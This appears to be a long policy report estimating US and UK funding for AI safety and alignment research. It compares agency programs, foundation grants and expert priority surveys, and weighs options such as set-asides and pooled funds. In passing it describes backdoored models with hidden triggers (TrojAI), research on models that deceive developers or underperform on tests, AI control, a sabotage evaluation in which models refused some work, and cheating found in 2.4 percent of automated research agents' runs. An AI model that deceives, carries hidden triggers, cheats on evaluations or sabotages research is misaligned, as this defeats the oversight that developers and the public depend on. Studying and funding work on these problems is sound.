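After President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, NSF retitled its web page on AI "Super Intelligence". NSF now says on the page that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". Scientists in the 1960s called that work artificial intelligence, so the agency has applied the new label to more than sixty years of research.

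Nothing on the page indicates that any program changed with the name. The National AI Research Institutes and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource both keep "AI" in their names. A link for scientists looking for funding in "SI" opens a search for "artificial intelligence". NSF describes the change as an update to its communications and says it invests more than $700 million a year.

The new name could still cause confusion about safety research. In the safety literature, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and controlling such a system is a recognized research problem. If agencies use the term for all AI, a search of federal grants for "super intelligence" might return grants for crop forecasting and medical imaging. An official could then report large spending on superintelligence even though very little of it funded research on controlling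 superhuman systems.

### DARPA, IARPA and hidden flaws

The military needs AI that keeps working when an enemy tries to fool it, so its research agencies have funded some of the government's most technical safety work. DARPA pays companies and universities to work on a defined problem for a few years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.

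| Program | Purpose | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | Help users understand why a model made a decision | Began in 2017, ended in 2021 |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (DARPA) | Protect models from inputs designed to fool them | Began in 2019, since ended |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Detect harmful behavior that an attacker has hidden in a model | Began in 2019 |
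| AI Quantified (DARPA) | Find mathematical guarantees of what a model can do | Began in 2024 |
| SABER (DARPA) | Attack military AI systems under realistic conditions to find weaknesses | Began in 2025 |

TrojAI is probably the closest of these to alignment research. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training may teach it to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger. A model that reads road signs, for example, might recognize every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker. In TrojAI, research teams built programs to detect such tampering, and NIST tested the programs on collections of models without revealing which models had been tampered with.

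The same methods might help find harmful behavior that nobody put there on purpose, but that is a harder problem. If a model learned to deceive its developers during ordinary training, there might be no small trigger to look for and no list of faulty models to check the detector against, like the one the organizers of a TrojAI test have.

DARPA's requested core AI funding for 2026 was $241.8 million, but the National Science and Technology Council gives no amounts for DARPA's AI safety and evaluation programs. The council lists IARPA as a participating agency but does not include it in the budget tables, so any total based on those tables omits IARPA's spending on TrojAI.

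The AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. Public budget documents don't confirm that the program exists, and the council's supplement, published ten months after the plan, lists no such program. DARPA could cite AI Quantified or SABER as partly meeting the goal, but both predate the plan, so presenting either one as the new program would be relabeling. DARPA may also have started something without publishing much about it, as military agencies sometimes do.

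### Testing at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy has a particular reason to test AI models because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. A company can test whether its chatbot answers questions about bombs, but its staff may not know whether an answer is dangerous, because judging that requires secret information that NNSA's scientists have.

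NNSA has worked with Anthropic on this problem since 2024. In 2025 they announced a filter meant to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about power plants. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks. Its members included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories.

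NNSA's core AI funding was $60.0 million in 2024 and an estimated $79.9 million in 2025. For 2026, NNSA requested $82.3 million and the rest of the Department of Energy requested $313.3 million. The National Science and Technology Council does not say how much of either request was for testing. Much of the department's AI research is meant to speed up science. A July 2025 budget law also gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems and, according to the House Science Committee, gave NNSA $115 million to use AI in its national security work. Neither amount is for AI safety, though some NNSA projects may include careful testing.

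National laboratories do most of this research, and they have powerful computers and staff with security clearances. But their results may be secret, in which case other scientists can't check a test for errors, and another agency may pay for the same test without knowing it exists. Secrecy is easier to justify for a test of nuclear knowledge than for research on whether models flatter their users, but the department has much less reason to fund research on flattery.

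### Health and transport regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether AI medical devices are safe and effective enough to sell, and its own scientists study how to test them. A program that finds tumors in scans might perform well at the hospital where its developers trained it and badly at another with different machines, so FDA has a direct interest in whether devices perform as well in ordinary use as they do in tests.

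FDA requested $36.4 million for AI research for 2026. Excluding temporary money, its funding was $38.8 million in 2024 and an estimated $33.4 million in 2025. The National Science and Technology Council does not separate safety research from work that helps FDA use AI. If FDA counted all of its AI research as safety research, as it did with its nanotechnology research, all $36.4 million could appear in a safety total.

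The Department of Transportation requested $3.0 million for core AI research and another $2.5 million for AI within cybersecurity. These figures cover the agencies responsible for aviation, highways and railroads, but not the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety and collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. Those reports are some of the best evidence of how AI performs outside a laboratory, but the AI research budget excludes the cost of collecting them. The department also reports no funding for robotics research, although it works on the subject.

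Like EPA and NIOSH in nanotechnology, FDA and the Department of Transportation have a strong interest in safety but little of the funding, about 2 percent of the core AI request. They are also responsible only for particular products. A company that sells an AI model for diagnosing disease may have to meet FDA requirements, but FDA has no comparable duty to check a general chatbot that gives bad advice on taxes or relationships.

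### Buying AI is not safety research

Federal contracts for AI are much larger than the research budgets. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them. If agencies used every option, the total could reach $91.8 billion, almost 99 percent of it from the Department of Defense.

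None of this belongs in an estimate of safety research without more information. A contract for software that sorts satellite images is a product purchase, not safety research, even if the software is reliable. Some contracts probably include testing, but its cost would be hard to separate from the price of the product. If the military spends 1 percent of a contract checking for dangerous failures, that work may not appear in the research tables or in a list of safety programs.

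The size of the contracts shows how many officials could use better evaluations. An agency about to spend $100 million on an AI system would benefit from knowing whether its test scores predict performance in the field. But the office that buys the system usually wants an answer about one product by a deadline. It has much less reason to pay for general research that would help other agencies choose their own systems.

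### A low and a high estimate

The US government probably provides between $15 million and $305 million a year for AI safety and evaluation research. This range comes from two estimates, and it is wide mainly because they count different things.

The low estimate counts only CAISI's 2026 funding, which is $10 million from Congress and half of its $10 million loan. It leaves out every university grant, DARPA program and national laboratory, so actual spending is almost certainly higher. CAISI also does some work that is not safety research, such as comparing American and Chinese progress in AI.

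The high estimate adds most of the research that agencies could plausibly report under a heading for AI safety.

| Part of the high estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| All of NIST's AI research in 2026, including CAISI | $56.0 million |
| Half of CAISI's loan | $5.0 million |
| All core AI research requested for FDA and Transportation | $39.4 million |
| AI research requested within the cybersecurity category | $65.6 million |
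| One-tenth of the core AI request for Defense, Energy and NSF | $139.0 million |
| **Total** | **$305.0 million** |

The last part is an assumption, and it accounts for almost half of the total. One-tenth is generous compared with nanotechnology in 2008, when these three agencies each spent a smaller share on safety. Using the 3.9 percent average for the whole nanotechnology initiative instead would reduce the high estimate to about $220 million.

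The percentage for AI may need to be higher, because a military system has to be reliable and resist attack to work. Each additional percentage point would add about $14 million. The estimate also relies partly on the President's request, and Congress gave NSF much more than he asked for. The estimate leaves out NIH because its AI research mostly concerns medical uses, and IARPA because its budget is not public.

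The request for all AI research, including AI work in other categories, was about $2.8 billion. The low estimate is about 0.5 percent of that, and the high estimate, $305 million, is about 11 percent. An audit that counted only projects mainly about safety, as GAO did for nanotechnology, would probably produce a total well below the high estimate. It would exclude many of the cybersecurity projects, which use AI to protect ordinary computers, and some of FDA's work. But it would also include safety research at universities and DARPA that the low estimate misses.

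If Congress approved the President's 2027 request for CAISI, the low estimate would rise from $15 million to $27 million. The high estimate could rise by much more if the Department of Defense described more of its existing AI research as safety work.

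## Which alignment questions lack a public funder

Some alignment questions have no federal program but get plenty of attention from companies or foundations. The federal total therefore doesn't show which questions go without money, and finding the neglected ones means looking at federal, company and foundation funding together.

### How to measure neglect

Grant records can make a subject look better or worse funded than it is. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that a member of the online forum LessWrong compiled, contains only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but it puts research attention to the subject at 37 times what that money would predict. This is probably because AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers, whose salaries don't appear in grant records. The dataset also shows Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rising from $6.6 million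 in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant for the general support of OpenAI.

A count of researchers would include company staff, but researchers often work on several questions at once, and AI agents now do some of the work. Funders can also be short of people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, predicts that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but if the post is right, some good proposals go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them, and more money alone wouldn't help.

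Papers are easier to count, but the total depends on how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found 1,282 safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2025, or 6.4 percent of all papers there. *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 for the same year, about 12 percent, at a smaller set of conferences that largely overlaps with Silva's. Silva's definition is narrower and excludes general work on reliability. Both counts omit unpublished company research.

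Expert judgment can reflect how valuable an answer would be, which the other measures can't. But the people who know most about a question usually work on it, so they would benefit if it got more funding.

### A survey of research priorities

The most detailed ranking comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mainly authors of papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. Each chose the fields they knew and rated areas from 1 to 5 on two scales:

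- *Importance* is how far the rater agrees that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability* is how far the rater agrees that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues scored each research area by multiplying its average ratings for importance and tractability. Tests for deception and related behavior ranked third with a score of 20.19, from averages of 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Practical work on testing and monitoring generally scored higher than theory.

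Many of these rankings rest on very few opinions. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and four rated deception. Sixteen rated research on finding hidden abilities, which includes testing whether models deliberately do badly on tests. They largely agreed on high marks, so its sixth place is more reliable. All the areas under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability got too few ratings to rank, which doesn't mean that experts thought them unimportant.

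Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area high marks on both scales. This is weak evidence that good opportunities are common, because they mostly rated their own fields. The survey also didn't ask how much work was already under way, so a high score alone doesn't show that an area is neglected.

### Where experts and researchers differ

Comparing the rankings with published work comes closer to measuring neglect. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers. An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

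| Subject | Survey rank, out of 76 ranked areas | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 13th to 60th | 761 | 19 |
| Overseeing highly capable systems | 32nd to 69th | 113 | 31, including all work on human feedback |
| Theory of how agents reason and choose | 53rd and 59th | 37 | No separate category |
| Interactions among many AI agents | 7th, 8th and 11th for the top three areas | 19 | 0 |
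| Deception | 3rd | 14 | 3, on honesty |
| Safe use of models that may be misaligned | 15th | 2 | 0 |

The categories don't match exactly, and each paper counts under only one subject. Even so, research on interacting agents stands out because experts rated it highly and little of it appeared in either count.

Interpretability already has 761 papers, but parts of it may still be neglected. In a ranking by experts, testing whether interpretability methods work came 13th, and searching for particular features and circuits inside models came 60th. The experts disagreed about that search more than about almost any other area. A funder who avoided all of interpretability because it is already well studied could miss the more valuable work on testing methods.

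Theoretical work on agents remained a tiny field, with about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025 by Silva's count. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent over that period because the rest of safety research grew.

Paper counts can be a badly misleading guide to funding, as the last row of the table shows. *AI control*, which is research on using models safely even if they are working against their users, accounts for only two conference papers. But it is no longer short of money. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the approach, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

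### How much foundations give

Manifund, which runs a grantmaking platform, lists 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety. The listed amounts total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. They also include policy work and training, and the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1.

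Foundations nevertheless now fund much more of this work than the US government does. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training in 2025, more than the high estimate of $305 million for all federal AI safety and evaluation research. Its largest AI safety grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant is more than ten times CAISI's 2026 budget.

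*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Much of this money was British. The dataset lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency, but $20 million for NSF. The foundations' plans for 2026 have probably put philanthropy ahead again.

The foundations that fund AI safety get their money from a small group of donors, so they may offer fewer of the independent judgments that help unusual ideas get funded than their number suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is the main donor to Coefficient Giving, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that both organizations, along with Schmidt Sciences, support the nonprofit FAR.AI. If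 Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, several funders would shrink at the same time. A federal program would have other weaknesses, but it wouldn't depend on the same donor.

### Ten questions and who pays for them

The federal column below covers only programs that agencies describe publicly, so it may miss individual NSF grants and unannounced military work.

| Question | Federal funder | Companies | Philanthropy | Closest agency mission |
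|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model help someone build a weapon or break into a network? | CAISI and Energy | Yes | OpenAI Foundation (planned) | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security |
| What is a model computing internally? | DARPA and NSF, in part | Yes, a leading topic | Schmidt Sciences | Defense, NSF |
| Does a model deceive its users or developers? | No named program | Yes | Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving | Defense, intelligence agencies |
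| Does a model act differently when it recognizes a test? | No named program | Some | Coefficient Giving | NIST |
| Can people safely use a model they don't trust? | Assigned to DARPA, but no confirmed program | Some | Coefficient Giving | Defense |
| How can people oversee a system more capable than they are? | No named program | Yes, mainly through human feedback | Coefficient Giving, probably through Resolution | NSF |
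| Do test scores predict behavior in ordinary use? | NIST in general, FDA for medical devices | Mainly for their own products | Coefficient Giving, for tests on realistic tasks | NIST, FDA |
| What goes wrong when many AI agents interact? | No named program | No safety papers by mid-2024 | Macroscopic | No clear fit |
| What determines a system's goals, and will it accept correction? | No named program | Little published | Corrigibility Research Fund | NSF |
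| Do published safety results hold up when others check them? | No general program | Weak incentive | No named program | NIST |

Research on AI deception has no named federal program, but it has other funders. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million in 2026 for ways to detect and steer deceptive behavior, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Industry also pays outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes more than $5 million for 11 projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of the projects is meant to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

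Funding for research on interacting agents is much scarcer. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities but also supports animal welfare and other causes, so its total budget of up to $100 million is a poor guide to its spending on this question. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave only $132,000 in its first round.

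Some questions are hard to place because researchers disagree about whether they concern safety. Silva's main subject is harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract. Several studies published as ethics research have found that safety measures themselves, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English. NIST might have been a natural funder of such work, but the AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for AI risks (Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues, 2025, *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*).

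### The case for leaving it to companies

If companies already do the most useful safety research, public money would mostly duplicate it or let them spend less of their own.

Companies already have reason to do safety research that improves their products, which is a good argument against subsidizing it. Delaney and colleagues examined whether each kind of safety research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its models more useful. Training on human ratings, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Work on human feedback made up 39 percent of the companies' safety papers, and the companies would probably have done most of it without a grant.

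In the same analysis, Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in company research on interacting agents, on systems that are safe by design, and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. A company can test how its own agents deal with each other, but it may be unable to test them against a competitor's newest agents before release. If purchasing agents from two companies learned to keep prices high together, each developer might see only part of the problem.

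These predictions are more than two years old, and companies can take up subjects they once ignored. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on AI control, but less than a year later O'Brien and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach, which Redwood Research had developed with foundation money. Outside funding can therefore be useful even if companies eventually take over the work.

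Companies are also poorly placed to check themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have reason to understate what its model can do if a high score would bring stricter rules. Outside checks seem rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) ran a small pilot audit of alignment papers from several parts of the field and found no independent verification in any of them.

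Britain has shown that a government can do some of this checking. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused some of the work. The public has more reason to trust this result than a company's report on its own model. But the government still relied on Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models, one of them before release.

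*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sensibly proposes that federal funding favor research that companies have little commercial reason to do or publish. This rule would support federal work on deception if the aim were to verify companies' claims, but it would be a much weaker reason to fund another method of training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

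### The case that money wouldn't help

A question may also go unfunded because nobody knows how to make progress on it. A program officer may be right to turn down a vague proposal about the goals of future AI systems, even if the subject is important.

The survey results contradict this explanation for several of the questions without a federal program. Experts rated the tractability of tests for deception at 4.25 and of tests of interacting agents at 4.14. Evaluation methods, which include making tests reflect real use, got 4.20 from 15 raters who mostly agreed with one another. Researchers think they could make progress on these questions within two years for $10 million.

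The explanation is more convincing for theory and for some work on oversight. Experts rated how much they agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress in each area, and their average ratings here were close to 3, or neutral. They gave 3.09 to research on agents that have to reason about themselves as part of the world, 3.25 to getting a model to reveal what it knows, and 3.22 to one proposal for using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

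Such an average can hide strong disagreement. Twelve experts rated the tractability of building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically, and the average was 3.33. But the variance was 2.97, out of a possible maximum of a little over 4, so some raters must have been very optimistic and others very pessimistic. A funder doesn't need the average expert to believe in an idea, and could test this one with a few small grants to the optimists.

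Some researchers are also willing to work on these questions. The Corrigibility Research Fund received more than 100 applications in its first round and funded eight, at an average of $16,500 each. Some of the rejected applications were surely weak, but a complete lack of proposals can't explain the lack of federal money. Coefficient Giving is providing $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. If it succeeds, questions that looked hopeless to the experts in early 2025 may become easier to fund.

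A low tractability rating can also mean that $10 million is too little. Controlling access to AI models to prevent theft scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such security work needs larger and longer programs. It already fits the missions of military and intelligence agencies, so the main obstacle is cost rather than the lack of a suitable agency.

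### What AI agents can take over

AI agents have recently made some alignment research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

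The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the results with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. For all seven faults that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

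The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost only about $4 an hour, not counting the chips. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

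The agents succeeded on problems where a score could show whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out harder subjects, such as overseeing a system that people can't easily judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in those cases agents could produce convincing research with a serious error that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then trust a system they shouldn't.

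Choosing what to study also remains difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice for 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would match that choice 77 percent of the time.

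Even that 77 percent overstates how much experts usually agree, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the scores were far apart and the researchers felt confident after discussing the proposals. Before discussion, agreement was 53 percent. Some researchers had misread a proposal, and others disagreed about whether a method would work.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four fields with papers that scientists went on to publish. The models were fairly good at identifying the subjects that scientists pursued but much worse at identifying the concrete approaches. An agency could probably use a model to list neglected questions, but would still need people to judge which projects might answer them.

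### Where public money would add most

If agents can cheaply reduce a fault once good tests for it exist, the supply of tests limits progress. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single test did not carry over to others, so each fault needs several different tests. Companies have little reason to pay for tests that their competitors can use, so public money would probably add more by funding new tests, and research on whether they measure the right thing, than by funding another way to improve scores on existing ones.

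Evidence from ordinary use is especially scarce. Only 0.8 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count, or about 17, used evidence from deployed systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only about 15 to 35 percent of papers on testing dealt in any depth with problems after release. Federal agencies use AI systems and could compare test scores with later performance without relying on a company's data. This work fits NIST's mission, but the agency's current targets reward reports on new models.

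Research on interacting agents is the other strong candidate. Experts consider it important and tractable, companies had published almost nothing on it by mid-2024, and no agency is clearly responsible for it. In July 2025, an IAPS researcher recommended adding it to the Action Plan's research on interpretability and control. A search of recent company work should come first, because the evidence on companies' publications is old and they now have many more agents to test.

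Small grants to many different projects suit research on theory and on oversight of very capable systems. Experts disagree too much for one panel's choice to be reliable, and current models can't yet be used to settle the disagreement. At the Corrigibility Research Fund's average grant of $16,500, $1 million would pay for about 60 projects. If each grant were $200,000, enough for a more substantial study, $10 million a year would still support 50.

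## How public AI safety funding could be structured

Congress could pay for research on neglected AI safety questions through existing agencies, a new agency, or a fund shared by several organizations. Governments have tried or seriously considered at least six structures for this. Britain has used three of them for AI safety since 2023, and the United States has older examples from genetics and energy research.

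### What a structure has to do

The record of the older initiatives suggests five criteria. A good structure would:

1. pay for questions that no agency's mission covers;
2. make relabeling difficult;
3. keep decisions away from people whose job is to promote AI;
4. survive a change of government;
5. judge proposals well, including unusual ones.

These criteria can conflict. A fund outside the White House's control is more independent, but it has fewer defenders when OMB is looking for cuts. Leading AI researchers might be the best judges of proposals, but many work for AI companies or hope to.

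### An audited inventory of projects

The cheapest change would be a public list of every federal project on AI safety, showing each project's cost, abstract and main purpose. Outside auditors would check the list each year. The list could also use PCAST's proposed split between research on AI and research that uses it.

A 2010 law required the government to publish an inventory of its programs, and 24 agencies listed more than 1,600 in 2013. GAO reported the next year that agencies had defined "program" differently, so readers could not use the lists to compare similar programs across the government. NIH has done better with its own grants, which its software sorts by their text into roughly 300 diseases and research areas. Anyone can look up the projects behind a category's total. One grant can count in full under several categories, but NIH applies the same definition to every grant in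 a category.

An inventory can reveal gaps in research, as GAO's nanotechnology audits did by comparing projects with a list of research needs, but it doesn't pay for any research. The White House never issued the reporting guidance that GAO asked for after those audits, so an audit that depends on the White House's cooperation might change little. Congress could require the audit by law and assign it to GAO, which works for Congress.

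### A set-aside

A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a larger budget for one purpose. The best-known research example is from the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, who led the work at NIH, promised to spend part of the budget studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. In 1993 Congress wrote a minimum of 5 percent into law. The money paid for research on questions such as whether insurers would use genetic tests to turn people away.

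Supporters could credit the program with a new field of research that few other funders wanted to pay for. But in 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations criticized it for lacking a way to turn its findings into policy. The genome office was also funding research on the problems its own work might cause, so a scholar who concluded that the whole project should slow down would have had to ask the project's promoters for the next grant.

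One reply is that a set-aside run by the technology's promoters is better than no money, and this one has lasted through several changes of government. Its funding also grows with the research budget. Five percent of the President's 2026 request for core AI research would be about $92 million.

Relabeling is a more serious problem for AI than it was for the genome program. That program had its own staff and calls for proposals, so it was fairly clear which grants belonged to it. If Congress told every agency to spend 5 percent of its AI money on safety, many could meet the target by relabeling work on reliable software or cybersecurity as safety. A set-aside would work better if agencies had to pay the money into a separate program.

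### One lead institute

A lead institute has its own budget and experts, and ministers hold it responsible for the subject. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

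The UK government is still expanding it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. Even spread over four years, that would be £30 million (about $40 million) a year, well above CAISI's 2026 budget.

The institute also has influence at the top of government. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had just sent him. In it, the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. The institute has kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties, which is good evidence that this funding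 can survive changes of government, although it doesn't show how much research the institute has added.

The role of the UK's AI Security Institute is becoming harder to define. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, and they may become less willing if its findings lead to new rules.

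Byrne raised a related problem at the hearing, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham had already proposed that independent experts check developers' work, perhaps from inside the developers' laboratories. He told Byrne that this and his three other principles were the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". A legal right of access would make an institute less dependent on companies, but ministers would have to be willing to enforce it.

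Funding can also make researchers dependent on AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its scientists could still criticize both companies, but replacing the credits might be expensive.

A lead institute can also become the only significant public funder. Besides testing models, the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project and two smaller grant programs. One is the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and aims to decide on applications in roughly ten weeks, according to the institute's *Grants*. Applicants must propose research that "would not otherwise occur", but they have an obvious reason to say their research qualifies.

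### A program-manager agency

In most agencies, scientists propose projects and reviewers score them. DARPA and the agencies modeled on it instead hire program managers for a few years each. A program manager chooses a goal, finds teams and stops work that isn't succeeding.

The most useful American evaluation is of ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA. In 2017 the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* found that the agency had supported research that no other funder was supporting at the time. Most cross-agency initiatives have weaker evidence that they led to research that would not have happened otherwise. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed closing ARPA-E, but Congress kept funding it.

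Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried this model on AI safety. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 and originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as balancing an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees of safety. A successful demonstration might persuade governments that companies should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action against those guarantees.

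The program's first director, David Dalrymple, changed course in November 2025, when ARIA was about to close applications for a team to develop specialized AI for the program. Dalrymple now expected companies to produce many of those abilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled that the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop. The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterward.

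ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs about programs. It later canceled a second call, for uses in physical systems such as power grids, and shifted its applied work toward cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time to matter. The program will end in late 2027.

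These changes show how easily a program manager can abandon a neglected question. An official who counted on ARIA to build the case for gatekeepers would have lost that work within two years. The program still has "AI" and "safeguarded" in its name, but much of its money now goes to proving that ordinary software is secure. That work could protect the public from attackers who use AI, but it doesn't show whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

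But continuing might have been worse. If Dalrymple was right about the companies, ARIA would have spent £18 million on research that they were about to do anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that projects already under way in both areas would continue, which was fair to existing grantees. But applicants lost out if they had written proposals for calls that ARIA then dropped.

### A pooled fund

The Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies and foundations, and the AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects. The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, a large sum for the subject at the time. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

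The total had reached £27 million by February 2026. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The selection worked as follows:

1. Assessors judged every application on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the strength of the team.
2. They chose 101 applicants, who then worked with the institute's staff to improve their plans and budgets.
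3. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in depth.
4. A moderation board considered the results, and the fund supported 60 projects.

About 7.5 percent of applications succeeded, close to the 7 percent success rate that NSF expects if Congress accepts the President's 2027 budget. The average grant was about £450,000. Funding all 41 rejected finalists at that average would have cost only about £18 million, though some of their proposals may have been weak.

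Some of the winning projects would be hard to place in a single US agency. For example, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, including how a system might behave differently if its designers made it forget things. This isn't obviously defense, energy or health research, and a computer science program might consider it economics.

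Another project shows why a pooled fund also needs an audit. Stanford researchers are testing an AI training method that should make the result easier to predict. They will also study whether a change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. Both aims are legitimate, but an auditor would have to decide whether the project is mainly about safety or about building better models.

Critics can object that AI companies help pay for research on the dangers of their own products. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects the fund chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Having the institute oversee the selection is a sensible protection, but a company can still influence a fund by threatening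 to leave it. No company should therefore contribute more than the others could replace.

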